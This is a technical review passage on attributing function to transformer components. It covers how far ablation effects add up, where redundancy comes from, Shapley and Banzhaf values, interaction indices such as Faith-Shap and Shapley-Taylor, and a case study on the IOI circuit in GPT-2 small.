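*Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026) measured interactions between heads and MLPs in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the IOI task. A greedy patching search found up to six important components for each of five pairs of names. Three of the resulting circuits contained both a head and an MLP. In each of these, Khemais zero-ablated the first head and the first MLP that the search had found, separately and together. Khemais then took the absolute difference between the joint effect and the sum of the single effects, and divided it by the sum of the absolute single effects. The results were 0.07, 0.12 and 0.33.

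The three pairs show that the interaction can be a third of the summed effects in a pretrained model. They can't establish a typical value, because there are only three, each from a different name pair and chosen by an arbitrary tie-break.

Khemais also analysed 18 ablations that spanned several layers in small transformers trained on a synthetic lookup task. The baseline was a frozen estimate, which subtracts the ablated components' original contributions and leaves everything else unchanged. Its median error was 0.30 logits. Part of the error occurs when each layer's components are ablated alone, and the rest is the interaction between layers. The median interaction was 0.59 logits, about twice the median total error, because the two parts often cancelled. For two heads in different layers, the single-layer errors summed to a median of 3.85 logits, while the total error was 0.11. An additive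 estimate can therefore predict a joint ablation well even when the components interact strongly.

### Where effects roughly add up

The pair measurements are easier to compare when each departure from additivity is expressed as a share of the summed single effects. This share is about 26% for feature pairs in Geneformer, within the 7–33% range for the three head-and-MLP pairs. It is roughly 21% for neurons in different layers of Llama-3.1-8B if the effects are sub-additive, and 35% if they are super-additive. It is 2–3% for the strongest neurons in Qwen3-4B.

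The effects of a few late-layer MLP neurons are roughly additive when the output is measured as a difference of logits, especially if the neurons are in the same layer. Each neuron changes the residual stream only a little, and few nonlinear steps remain before the output. Additivity is less reliable for attention heads, whose interactions depend on their roles. On the indirect object identification (IOI) task in GPT-2 small, some pairs of heads interact by more than 0.5 logits, while others hardly interact. Summing single effects is a poor way to estimate the combined effect of most of a layer's heads, or effects on outcomes such as translation quality and refusal.

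### Why training spreads a function over several components

One explanation is weight decay, a penalty on the sum of squared weights. Suppose the contributions of n interchangeable components must sum to 1. The penalty is 1 if one component contributes the whole total, but n × (1/n)² = 1/n if all contribute equally. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) applies this reasoning to grokking, in which a network generalises long after it has fitted its training data. Once the task loss is negligible, weight decay dominates the updates and spreads weight across all functionally equivalent solutions.

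This explains shared work better than it explains backups. If n components contribute equally to a plain sum, removing one reduces the total by exactly 1/n, and the effects are additive. The components become backups only if something downstream saturates, so that part of the total is enough. The advantage of sharing also depends on how weights combine. If each contribution is the product of two weights, such as a neuron's input and output weights, the minimum penalty is the same however the total is split.

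Noise during training can also affect how layers divide a computation between them. In *Learning the identity*, Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer linear network with residual connections to reproduce its input from noisy examples. Zero weights in both layers solve this task, and so does any pair of layers in which the second undoes the first. All these solutions have the same expected loss, but stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights from small random batches, drifts towards those with the smallest average squared gradient. When the noise is stronger in some directions than in others, the first layer learns to stretch the noisier directions and the second learns to shrink them back.

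Ablation can make two layers of such a network each appear important even though the network could do without both. Suppose the first layer doubles a coordinate and the second halves it. Removing the first layer's learned weights halves the output, removing the second's doubles it, and removing both changes nothing. But Arditi and colleagues found that the weights collapsed to zero when they wrote each weight matrix as a product of two, so the result depends on details of the architecture. Their network is also linear and splits a function across successive layers, so it doesn't explain interchangeable heads that work in parallel.

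Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout led to the backups in GPT-2. Dropout rewards backups more directly because the network must still work when some of its parts are missing. Redundancy can also come from the input. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites a study of Llama-2 7B in which several parallel pathways, each drawing on a different part of the text, write the same answer during step-by-step reasoning.

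There is little direct evidence on when redundancy appears. Michel and colleagues repeated their pruning experiment throughout the training of a small German-to-English model. In the first two epochs (passes through the training data), performance fell in proportion to the share of heads removed, as it would if all heads made equal, additive contributions. From the tenth epoch onwards, the model could lose up to 40% of its heads and keep 85–90% of its original score. Training had made the heads' contributions less equal, which is not what would be expected if it pushed heads to share work equally. The experiment doesn't show whether the expendable heads were backups or idle.

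## Shapley values for heads, neurons and other components

When components interact, the effect of removing one depends on which others are still working. The Shapley value averages this effect over these situations to give each component a single score. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Researchers have since used it to score genes, brain regions, artificial neurons and attention heads.

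### An average over all orders

Suppose an experimenter ablates all n components, restores them one at a time in a random order, and records how much the output measure rises when component i comes back. The Shapley value of i is the average of this rise over all n! orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ], summed over every coalition S without i

The rise depends on which components came back before i, but not on their order, so the sum can run over coalitions instead of orders. As *Compositional RL* (2026) explains, the weight of a coalition S is the fraction of orders in which the members of S come before i and all the others come after it.

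In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) write the formula in a form that is easier to interpret. They average i's contribution over all coalitions of the same size, then average the results over the n possible sizes. Component i's contribution to the empty coalition is its denoising score, and its contribution to the coalition of all other components is its noising score. With two components, the Shapley value is the mean of these two scores, but with 144 heads their combined weight is only 1/72.

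Each component has a Shapley value of 0.5 in all three basic cases. In an OR pair, the component restored first raises the output by 1 and the second adds nothing. In an AND pair, the first adds nothing and the second adds 1. In the additive pair, each adds 0.5 in either order.

The Shapley value thus gives redundant components credit that they don't get from noising, but it doesn't show that they are redundant. A component that scores 0.5 may have a perfect substitute, or it may be indispensable. The component's average contribution at each coalition size distinguishes these cases, because in an OR the contribution falls as the coalition grows, and in an AND it rises. An experimenter who estimates Shapley values already has this information and loses it only in the last step, when averaging across coalition sizes.

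If a head and its bypass are the two players, the head's Shapley value is the mean of its PIE and NIE. In the IOI task, this is 1.43 for name mover 9.9 and 0.60 for S-inhibition head 8.6. The mean doesn't show how each head's effect depends on the bypass. Head 9.9 matters mostly when the bypass is corrupted (2.575, compared with 0.294 when it is clean), while 8.6 matters only when the bypass is clean (1.214, compared with −0.021 when it is corrupted).

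### The axioms

The Shapley value is the only scoring rule that satisfies four conditions:

- **Efficiency.** The scores sum to v(N) − v(none). Ablating all 144 heads of GPT-2 small lowers the IOI logit difference by 3.68, so the heads' Shapley values for that ablation would sum to 3.68. Noising scores have no such constraint.
- **Symmetry.** Two components that make the same difference to every coalition get the same score. Exact copies of a head therefore score alike, whereas a greedy circuit search keeps one and discards the other.
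- **Null player.** A component that makes no difference to any coalition scores zero. Ghorbani and Zou give the example of a neuron whose parameters are all zero. A backup head that is idle in normal runs isn't a null player, because it matters in some coalitions.
- **Additivity.** If the output measure is a sum of two measures, each component's score is the sum of its two scores. The score for an average over 1,000 prompts is therefore the average of the scores for the individual prompts. Ghorbani and Zou point out that hospitals could use this property to combine scores without sharing patient data.

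The proof of uniqueness in *Neuron Shapley* also shows what the score does with interactions. It rewrites v as a weighted sum of simple games, each of which pays 1 if a certain set R is intact and 0 otherwise. The null player condition gives components outside R nothing, symmetry and efficiency split the payoff equally within R, and additivity combines the games. The result is

φᵢ = Σ c_R / |R|, summed over every set R that contains i

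For a single component, c_R is the denoising score. For a larger set, it is the interaction among the members, measured with everything else ablated. The Shapley axioms require each interaction to be split equally among its members, so an interaction among three heads adds a third of c_R to each head's Shapley value.

Equal splitting can hide large interactions. Ghorbani and Zou describe two neurons that improve performance only if both are present or both are absent, and do harm if only one is present. They use this example to argue that the formula accounts for interactions. But if the two good states are equally good, each neuron's Shapley value is exactly zero, because the harm from restoring one neuron first cancels the benefit from restoring it second.

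### The Banzhaf value

The Banzhaf value averages over the same contributions but gives every coalition equal weight:

βᵢ = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) Σ [ v(S and i) − v(S) ], summed over every coalition S without i

The Banzhaf value is the expected contribution of i when a separate coin toss decides whether each other component is intact. It satisfies every condition above except efficiency. *NeuroGame Transformer* (2026) uses both Shapley and Banzhaf values, but its players are the tokens in a text rather than components of a network.

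The two values agree for pairs but diverge in larger groups. In each structure below, the output is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise:

| Structure | Noising | Denoising | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of ten suffices | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.002 |
| All ten needed | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.002 |
| Any two of three suffice | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| A with either B or B′: score of A | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
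| A with either B or B′: score of B or B′ | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

The rows with two zeros are the best argument for either average, because both averages give nonzero values to components that patching misses in both directions. The backup B′ is also the component that a circuit can omit and still pass the faithfulness and whole-circuit removal tests.

The Banzhaf value is hard to apply to a whole transformer because it includes each of the other components with probability one half. In a model with 144 heads, about 95% of coalitions contain between 60 and 83 of the other 143, so the value mainly measures a head's effect when about half of the others are ablated. The Shapley value instead gives equal total weight to each coalition size, from none of the other heads to all 143.

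Neither score is enough to decide which components to keep. Ten interchangeable heads with a Shapley value of 0.1 each would rank below a head that adds 0.2 on its own, so pruning the ten lowest-scoring heads would remove the whole group. The two highest-scoring components are also not always the best pair. If A always adds 0.6, and B and C add 1 together but nothing alone, the Shapley values of A, B and C are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, so A ranks first even though B and C are the best pair.

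### Leave-one-out scores

Most patching studies report noising or single-ablation scores, known in other fields as leave-one-out scores. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, show that these are not Shapley values in general. With n components, the leave-one-out score has a weight of only 1/n in the Shapley average, and the remaining weight goes to the component's contributions to smaller coalitions. Their example is an OR pair, whose members have leave-one-out scores of zero but equal, nonzero Shapley values.

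Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's formal proposition is too strong. It rules out any agreement between leave-one-out scores and Shapley values unless a component's contribution comes solely from joining the full set of others. In an additive network, a component makes the same contribution to every coalition, so the two scores are identical. Their own result on attention flow is another counterexample. Attention flow measures how much can pass through each token in a graph of attention weights, and they prove that it is a Shapley value when the payoff is the total flow and all the tokens are in the same layer. In that game, blocking one token doesn't change the flow through the others, so attention flow is also a leave-one-out score. The game has no interactions, and its payoff is not the model's output, so the result offers little guidance on how to handle backups.

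### Estimating the values

Exact Shapley values require a run for every coalition, so for large sets researchers usually sample random orders. For each order, they start from the intact network, ablate the components one at a time, and credit each with the drop it causes. Every run except the first and last is used twice, as the "after" measurement for one component and the "before" measurement for the next. A thousand orders of 144 heads therefore take about 143,000 runs, each over the whole set of prompts.

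The drops within an order always sum to v(N) − v(none), so the estimates satisfy efficiency exactly. Their standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of orders. A member of an OR pair contributes 0 in half the orders and 1 in the other half, so after 1,000 orders its estimate has a standard error of about 0.016.

Sampled text adds another source of noise. *llmSHAP* (2025), which scores parts of a prompt, warns that some Shapley axioms can fail if each measurement samples a new output. Logit differences avoid this problem because they don't depend on sampling.

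**Truncation** stops each removal order early. Ghorbani and Zou studied Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters (channels that each detect one pattern across the image). Randomly removing about a tenth of them ruined its accuracy. After that, further removals made almost no difference, so the program skipped those runs and assigned the remaining filters a contribution of zero in that order. This made the procedure about ten times faster.

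Held and Yang (2022), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, also truncate, but they do so to measure what heads do when most of the network is present. They stop each order when fewer than half the attention heads remain, which changes the quantity they estimate. If we average only over orders that reach the component before the cutoff, then for a pair in a large network, an OR member scores about 0.25, an AND member 0.75 and an additive member 0.5. Truncation therefore moves the score towards the noising score and partly restores the bias against redundant components.

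**Bandit-style stopping** continues sampling only where more runs can change a decision. It is named after the multi-armed bandit, the problem of choosing which slot machine to try next. Ghorbani and Zou wanted to find the 100 most important filters, so they stopped sampling a filter once its confidence interval lay clearly above or below the hundredth-largest value. In a smaller network, this took 8.7% as many samples as plain sampling, and the two methods' scores had a rank correlation of 0.988.

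Held and Yang wanted to find harmful heads, so they stopped sampling a head once its score was probably positive. Their error bound after t samples is

σ √(2 log(3/δ) / t) + 3R log(3/δ) / t

where σ is the standard deviation of the head's contributions, R is their range, and δ is the permitted chance of error. With their settings of R = 1 and δ = 0.1, the second term alone is 10.2/t. Even a head whose contribution never varied would need more than 1,000 samples to bring the bound below 0.01, or one percentage point of accuracy.

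The full Inception-v3 analysis took 21 hours on 100 machines. It used 3,000 orders, most of which ended before the 1,500th filter. That makes about 4.5 million runs on batches of 128 images, although the total given in the paper is ten times as high.

### From lesion studies to artificial networks

Neuroscientists faced the same problem with brain lesions. In the Sprague effect, a second lesion partly or completely restores a behaviour that the first one disrupted. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004), in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, introduced multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, which calculates Shapley values from experiments that disable several elements at once. They applied it to a model of the circuit that controls lamprey swimming and to experiments that temporarily cooled parts of cats' brains.

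Biologists can rarely test every combination. In *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* (2005), Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues had results for 21 of the 32 combinations of five yeast genes that help repair DNA, and used a regression model to predict the other 11. The model explained 79.6% of the variance in held-out combinations. For eight pairs of neurons in a worm, they had results for only 31 of 256 combinations.

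The yeast data show how Shapley values treat a component that everything else needs. Kaufman and colleagues summarised repair performance as

F = RAD18 × (0.26 REV3 + 0.17 RAD24 + 0.12 ELG1 + 0.20 REV3·RAD24 + 0.15 REV3·ELG1 + 0.10 RAD24·ELG1)

where each gene is 1 if intact and 0 if deleted. According to this formula, deleting RAD18 alone stops repair completely. But each term also needs one or two other genes, so RAD18 has to share the credit, and its Shapley value is only 0.425. The other three get 0.247, 0.185 and 0.143, in the order in which they appear in the formula. The fifth gene, CTF18, contributed too little to appear.

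Researchers can run the missing combinations in an artificial network. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, evolved a small network that played Space Invaders and scored 337 points on average, against 148 for random play. They compared single lesions with Shapley values from 1,000 sampled orders. Neuron 0 had the highest Shapley value, although removing it alone had little effect on the score. Neurons 4 and −5 appeared harmful in the single lesions, whereas neuron −4 appeared harmful in the Shapley analysis (negative numbers denote inputs).

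Neuron 0 also shows why the results of single lesions can be confusing. Cutting its connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection, but removing the whole neuron did almost none. This is probably because the neuron inhibits itself and disrupts the rest of the network without that inhibition.

Dixit and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Game-Theoretic Attribution of Function of Neural Units*, extended the method to large models. They measured a unit's contribution to every output pixel, token or logit separately. Additivity makes this possible, because the same ablated runs can serve all the output measures. One of the models they studied, the language model Mixtral-8x7B, divides each MLP layer into eight alternative networks called experts. Sampling 1,000 orders of its 256 experts would take about 255,000 runs.

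### Filters and attention heads

Neuron Shapley was the first demonstration at this scale on a standard image classifier. Ghorbani and Zou ablated each filter by fixing it at its average output. Removing the 10 filters with the highest Shapley values lowered the accuracy of Inception-v3 from 74% to 38%, and removing 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. When filters were chosen by neuron conductance, a gradient-based method, it took about twice as many to lower accuracy as much as removing the 30 with the highest Shapley values.

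They also ranked filters by their importance for recognising one kind of object, such as zebras or carousels. Removing the filters with the highest Shapley values harmed recognition more than removing those with the highest leave-one-out scores. This comparison is the most relevant to interactions. In a separate model that classified faces by gender, removing the filters with the most negative Shapley values raised accuracy on black women from 54.7% to 81.9%.

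In an experiment on redundancy, they trained a second copy of the face model with filter dropout, which randomly disables filters during training. This copy's Shapley values were more concentrated around zero, and almost half its filters could be removed, starting with the lowest-scoring ones, without much harm. Removing the 30 highest-scoring filters still destroyed its performance, so dropout had reduced but not eliminated its dependence on a few filters.

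Held and Yang used Shapley values to remove harmful heads from XLM-R, a multilingual text model with 144 attention heads. They trained it on English examples only and estimated each head's contribution to accuracy in other languages from 512 examples per language. They then ablated every head whose Shapley value was very likely negative, without further training. Three separate runs selected the same heads.

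On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, removing between 4 and 9 heads per language raised accuracy in all 15 languages, by an average of 1.6 percentage points. Removing the same number of heads by gradient-based importance raised accuracy by an average of 0.4 points, and removing random heads lowered it by 3.5. One head was helpful for Swahili but harmful for the other 14 languages.

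Their largest gain came from labelling parts of speech in Chinese, where removing 18 heads raised accuracy from 50.2% to 62.6%. But removing 18 random heads also raised it, to 55.3%, so about two-fifths of the gain didn't depend on the choice of heads. On the same task, the method found no harmful heads in 7 of the 13 languages.

These results show that Shapley values can find harmful heads, but not that averaging over coalitions was necessary. The gradient-based score measures how sensitive the loss is to a head but not whether the head helps or harms, and the experiment didn't compare Shapley values with ordinary single-ablation scores, which do have a sign.

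### Channels within a head, and whole layers

Some recent work keeps the number of players small. *Circuit Fingerprints* divides each attention head's contribution among its query, key and value. With three players, the formula reduces to

φ_Q = ⅓ [v(Q) − v(none)] + ⅙ [v(QK) − v(K)] + ⅙ [v(QV) − v(V)] + ⅓ [v(QKV) − v(KV)]

On IOI in GPT-2 small, the query accounts for most of the name movers' contribution, while the key accounts for most of the S-inhibition heads'. The name mover result fits the published circuit, in which the S-inhibition heads influence where the name movers attend. The query and key jointly determine attention, so they probably interact strongly. But the Shapley value splits their pairwise interaction equally between them, so that interaction can't explain why one of them dominates.

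The value function in *Circuit Fingerprints* measures how well the head's output aligns with the direction that separates the two answers, not how the model's answer changes. A later head might cancel the signal or not use it. The Shapley values also weight the connections into each head. The resulting circuits came close to those of a gradient-based method, but this comparison tests the whole procedure, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of the weights.

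*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) scores attention heads in GPT-2, BERT and TinyLlama with a shortened Shapley formula that adds half of each pairwise interaction to a head's individual term and ignores interactions among three or more heads. It computes these terms from the entropy of the heads' attention patterns, a measure of how varied they are, not from ablation. A high score therefore describes a statistical property and is not evidence that the output depends on the head.

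Layers are another option because even large models have relatively few of them. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) removes sets of layers from language models and scores each set by dividing the original model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) by the reduced model's. It samples separately for each number of retained layers, so the data include both lightly and heavily pruned models. A regression surrogate can then estimate the scores of untested sets.

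### What the average means

Every Shapley value depends on the baseline, meaning the activation that replaces an absent component's own. Ghorbani and Zou used averages, Held and Yang used zeros, and *Circuit Fingerprints* used activations from a corrupted prompt. The efficiency property requires the values to sum to v(N) − v(none), so their total depends on the baseline. Fakhar and Hilgetag interpret a value of 80 points as almost a quarter of their network's score of 337. But if the network still scored 148 with every neuron disabled, as random play does, the values would sum to only 189, and 80 points would be 42% of the total. A different baseline can also change the interactions between components, and rescaling the values cannot correct for that.

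A second objection is that the Shapley value gives equal weight to coalitions of every size, whereas a model in normal use always has all its components. For Inception-v3, about 90% of the weight falls on networks that no longer work, and nearly all the credit comes from the first tenth of each removal sequence. Ablating a single head also produces a network that never occurred in training, but removing one head is a much smaller change than removing 70. Held and Yang truncate at half the heads, which keeps the runs closer to normal but gives up the guarantees that make the Shapley value unique.

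The hardest objection to answer is that the Shapley axioms are about dividing a payoff fairly, and fairness doesn't apply to the components of a network. Each component in an AND pair gets a Shapley value of 0.5, but ablating one component changes the output by either 0 or 1. Nothing about the mechanism requires the scores to sum to the total effect or interacting components to get equal shares.

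The Shapley value has a causal meaning as the expected result of a randomised experiment, which picks a coalition size at random, picks a random coalition of that size, and measures what the component adds. The question is then whether this is the right experiment. It may well be for *Compositional RL*, whose players are whole language models that work in teams, because a model can end up in many different teams. It may be less suitable for an attention head, which always works with the same partners.

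Shapley values are most useful for screening components. A clearly nonzero value shows that a component matters in some context, even if noising and denoising both miss it. The value can't show which context that is, or whether another component could replace this one.

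## Indices that measure interactions among components

The Shapley value divides each interaction among the components that take part in it, so it can't show which components interact. Interaction indices give separate scores to pairs and larger sets. Most of them come from game theory or from research on how models use inputs such as words. They need only a value function, so they apply equally well to attention heads. All of them summarize the same measurements in fewer numbers, and the choice of index can change the sign of a pair's score.

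### Möbius coefficients

The Möbius coefficient of a set of components is the part of its value that no smaller subset accounts for. Game theorists also call it the Harsanyi dividend. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, define it as

m(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T|−|R|) v(R), summed over all R ⊆ T

These are the coefficients c_R in the Shapley formula: denoising scores for single components and, for pairs, the interaction with all the others ablated. For three components, writing v(AB) for the value when only A and B are intact, the coefficient is

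m(ABC) = v(ABC) − v(AB) − v(AC) − v(BC) + v(A) + v(B) + v(C) − v(none)

Adding up the coefficients of all the subsets of S, including the empty set, gives back v(S) exactly:

v(S) = Σ m(T), summed over all T ⊆ S

This follows from substituting the definition of m(T) and counting how often each v(R) appears. It appears once for every set T that contains R and is contained in S, with a plus sign if T has an even number of members beyond R and a minus sign if odd. Every v(R) with R smaller than S has as many plus signs as minus signs and cancels, which leaves only v(S).

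A behaviour that needs A and either B or B′ has the nonzero coefficients m(AB) = 1, m(AB′) = 1 and m(ABB′) = −1, which sum to 1 when all three components are intact. B and B′ are perfect substitutes, but neither has any effect while A is ablated, so their pairwise coefficient m(BB′) is zero and their redundancy appears only in the three-way coefficient.

The coefficients contain the same information as the value function, so there is one for each subset of components. Ten heads have 1,024 coefficients, while a summary with one score per head and one per pair has 55 scores.

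A pair's interaction depends on its context, the set C of other components that are intact. In context C, it is

I(A, B | C) = v(C with A and B) − v(C with A) − v(C with B) + v(C)

This equals the sum of the Möbius coefficients of all the sets that consist of A, B and zero or more members of C. For B and B′, it is 0 when C is empty and −1 when C contains A. An index has to average over contexts to give each pair one score.

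### Three ways to average over contexts

The **Shapley interaction index** is the change in A's Shapley value when B goes from always ablated to always intact. Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens gave it an axiomatic basis in 1999. In *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019), Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal proposed an alternative whose scores sum to the total effect. Like a truncated Taylor series, the **Shapley-Taylor index** has exact lower-order terms and a remainder that contains everything else. If the largest sets it scores are pairs, each individual component's score is its Möbius coefficient, and the pair scores include all the higher-order effects.

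**Faith-Shap**, from Tsai and colleagues, treats the scores as a regression problem. It chooses the single and pair scores whose sums best approximate v(S) over all coalitions, with an exact match for the empty and full coalitions. The squared error for a coalition of s components has a weight proportional to

(n − 1) / [binom(n, s) · s · (n − s)]

where binom(n, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. With single scores only, the same regression gives the Shapley values.

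The table compares the three indices when pairs are the largest sets they score. The number of components in the context is c.

| | Shapley interaction | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of one context in a pair score | c!(n−c−2)!/(n−1)! | 2·c!(n−c−1)!/n! | 6·(c+1)!(n−c−1)!/(n+1)! |
| Context sizes with the most total weight | All equal | Small | Medium |
| Share of a k-way coefficient in each pair's score | 1/(k−1) | 2/(k(k−1)) | 6/(k(k+1)) |
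| Single scores | Shapley values | Denoising scores | Fitted jointly with the pair scores |
| All scores sum to v(N) − v(none) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Single scores free of interactions | No | Yes | No |
| Best fit to v under the weights above | No | No | Yes |

All three indices are linear in v, treat interchangeable components alike, and give zero to any pair that contains a component with no effect. According to *SHAP-IQ* (2023), only cardinal interaction indices, which are weighted sums of interactions over contexts, meet these conditions. They differ from one another only in their weights.

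The Shapley interaction index exaggerates interactions among many components. If a behaviour worth 1 needs all ten heads being scored, each of the 45 pairs scores 1/9, so the pair scores alone sum to 5. Dhamdhere and colleagues mention a correction that subtracts half of each pair score from the Shapley values of its two members. The corrected Shapley values and the pair scores then sum to the total effect. An extension of this correction to larger sets is called n-SII or k-SII, where k is the size of the largest sets it scores.

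In an example from Tsai and colleagues, the three indices disagree about whether a pair helps, harms or does neither. Eleven people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each contributes 1, and each pair loses p through friction, so v(S) is |S| minus p times the number of pairs in S. With p = 0.1, the pair scores are

| Index | Pair score | Weight of the empty context |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | +0.1 | 18% |
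| Shapley interaction | 0 | 10% |
| Faith-Shap | −0.091 | 4.5% |

A pair's interaction is −0.1 whenever two or more other people are present. The disagreement comes from the smaller contexts. The interaction is +1.9 with nobody else present, because two people can do a task that one can't, and −1.1 with one other person present.

Like the Shapley value, these indices give little weight to a transformer's normal state. In a model with 144 heads, the interaction between two heads when all the others are intact has a weight of 0.7% in the Shapley interaction index, 0.03% in Faith-Shap and 0.01% in Shapley-Taylor. Measuring that interaction directly takes only four runs, so an experimenter who wants to know how two heads interact in normal use has little reason to compute an index.

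### Three-way XOR

Aghilar and colleagues argue that no single signed score can show whether a component's contribution is unique, redundant or synergistic. Their test case is three-way XOR, which takes three random bits and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. They replace an absent bit with a random one, so the expected output is 1/2 unless all three bits are intact. Keeping only one or two bits intact doesn't change this expectation, so the Möbius coefficients for single bits and pairs are zero. The three-way coefficient is +1/2 if the correct output is 1 and −1/2 if it is 0.

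Their theorem divides indices into "faithful" ones, which score every pair 0, and "projective" ones, which score every pair +1/4 or −1/4. But which group an index belongs to can depend on the largest set it scores:

| Index | Pair score, pairs as the largest sets | Pair score, triples as the largest sets |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | ±1/4 | ±1/4 |
| Shapley-Taylor | ±1/6 | 0 |
| Faith-Shap | ±1/4 | 0 |

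The theorem's classification of Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap as faithful is correct only if they also score triples. In that case, a pair score of 0 is correct, and the triple's score of ±1/2 contains the whole effect. If the indices stop at pairs, they too project the three-way effect onto lower-order scores.

The sign is also a less serious problem, because it depends on which quantity the indices explain. In the theorem, they explain the function's output, so a pair scores +1/4 when the output is 1 and −1/4 when it is 0. The mechanism is the same in both cases, so the negative score does not indicate redundancy. Aghilar and colleagues compute their own scores from a loss, which measures whether the output is right. If they had used the same loss for the Shapley interaction index, every pair would have scored +1/4 on every input, correctly indicating synergy. Patching experiments on the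 logit difference also measure whether the output is right.

They also trained small networks on XOR and found that their own scores were up to 411 times as large as those of standard indices. The theorem can't explain that figure for the Shapley interaction index, because the exact values are 1/2 and 1/4, a ratio of 2. The larger ratio may have arisen because positive and negative index scores cancelled when averaged over inputs.

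Aghilar and colleagues limit the theorem to three-way XOR and say it is not a general impossibility result. They expect the same problem in systems whose nonzero Möbius coefficients all belong to sets of three or more. A behaviour that needs any two of three components is a simpler case for their broader claim. Each pair has an interaction of +1 when the third component is ablated and −1 when it is intact. The Shapley interaction index averages these to 0, the same score it gives components that don't interact. Dhamdhere and colleagues used this kind of function, a majority vote, to argue against the index.

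### Minimum, maximum and standalone gain

Instead of averaging over contexts, Aghilar and colleagues keep the extremes. The gain from component i in context C is v(C with i) − v(C), where v is the negative of the loss. Over all contexts, they record the smallest gain, the largest gain, and the standalone gain π, which is the gain when every other component under study is absent. They then define

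- unique contribution U = smallest gain
- redundancy R = π − U
- synergy S = largest gain − π

The three parts always sum to the largest gain. The terms come from partial information decomposition, which divides up statistical information, but here they describe the effects of interventions.

This works as intended for the two-component cases. An OR pair has R = 1, an AND pair has S = 1, and an additive pair has U = 0.5, and the other parts are zero in each case. In larger groups, R can miss redundancy. When a behaviour needs A and either B or B′, the gain from B is 0 if nothing else is intact, 1 if only A is intact, and 0 if both A and B′ are intact. B therefore has U = 0, R = 0 and S = 1. R is zero even though B′ is a perfect substitute for B, because R measures only how far the gain falls below its standalone value, which is already zero for B.

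The scores for pairs avoid this problem. Pair synergy is the largest positive value of I(A, B | C) in any context, and pair redundancy is the size of the largest negative value. This is how they compare with the averages for groups of three:

| Structure and pair | Shapley interaction or Faith-Shap | Shapley-Taylor | Pair synergy | Pair redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive: any pair | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
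| All three needed: any pair | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
| Any one suffices: any pair | −1/2 | −2/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Any two suffice: any pair | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| A with either B or B′: A and B | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1 | 0 |
| A with either B or B′: B and B′ | −1/2 | −1/3 | 0 | 1 |

Using two numbers distinguishes a pair that never interacts from one that interacts in opposite ways in different contexts. But the maximum may come from a context that never arises in normal use, and the score doesn't identify that context. Extremes are sensitive to noise, which tends to lower the smallest gain and raise the largest one. Sampling only some contexts can miss the true extremes, which has the opposite effect.

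In a test with eight inputs whose roles were known in advance, Aghilar and colleagues recovered unique contributions and pair synergy well, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.91. They recovered redundancy much less well, with correlations of 0.19 for single inputs and 0.26 for pairs, which is a serious weakness for anyone looking for backup components.

To reduce noise, they measure each interaction with "diamond sampling". The program picks a pair and a context, then runs the four coalitions C, C with A, C with B, and C with both, using the same random replacements for the absent components. With K repetitions, the variance of the estimate is

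(1/K) [V − 2(adjacent − diagonal)]

V is the sum of the variances of the four runs. "Adjacent" is the sum of the covariances between coalitions that differ by one component, and "diagonal" is the same sum for coalitions that differ by two. Diamond sampling therefore helps if coalitions that differ by one component give more similar results than those that differ by two. This held for all 45 pairs of heads in the experiment below, where the variance was lower by a median factor of 886. It didn't hold for XOR, where diamond sampling made the estimate slightly noisier.

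The factor of 886 overstates the practical benefit. The comparison method drew a separate random context for each of the four terms, but the definition of I(A, B | C) already requires the same context for all four. With mean ablation, there are no random replacements to share, so the whole gain comes from using a common context.

### Ten heads of the IOI circuit

Aghilar and colleagues applied their scores to ten heads of GPT-2 small on the IOI task: all three name movers, all four S-inhibition heads, and one head each from the induction, duplicate token and previous token classes. They ran all 1,024 coalitions of these heads on 30 prompts and repeated this with five random seeds. They fixed absent heads at their average activations over 30 sentences with three unrelated names. The other 134 heads, including the backups and negative name movers, were not players and kept running in every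 coalition. The loss was the negative logit difference, so a positive gain means a head helps. The experiment took about 21 minutes on one CPU.

| Head | Class | Standalone gain π | U | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | −0.052 | −0.271 | 0.219 | 0.586 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 0.153 | −1.214 | 1.368 | 0.038 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.235 | −0.245 | 0.010 | 1.018 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 0.467 | 0.320 | 0.147 | 1.348 |
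| 5.5 | Induction | 0.369 | 0.222 | 0.148 | 1.139 |
| 4.11 | Previous token | −0.020 | −0.041 | 0.021 | 0.461 |

The standalone gain is measured by restoring one head while the other nine are ablated, so it differs from the ordinary patching score for a single head, which is measured by ablating that head and leaving everything else intact. The main finding, that heads 9.9, 10.0 and 4.11 score near zero in activation patching but have substantial synergy, depends on treating the two measurements as the same.

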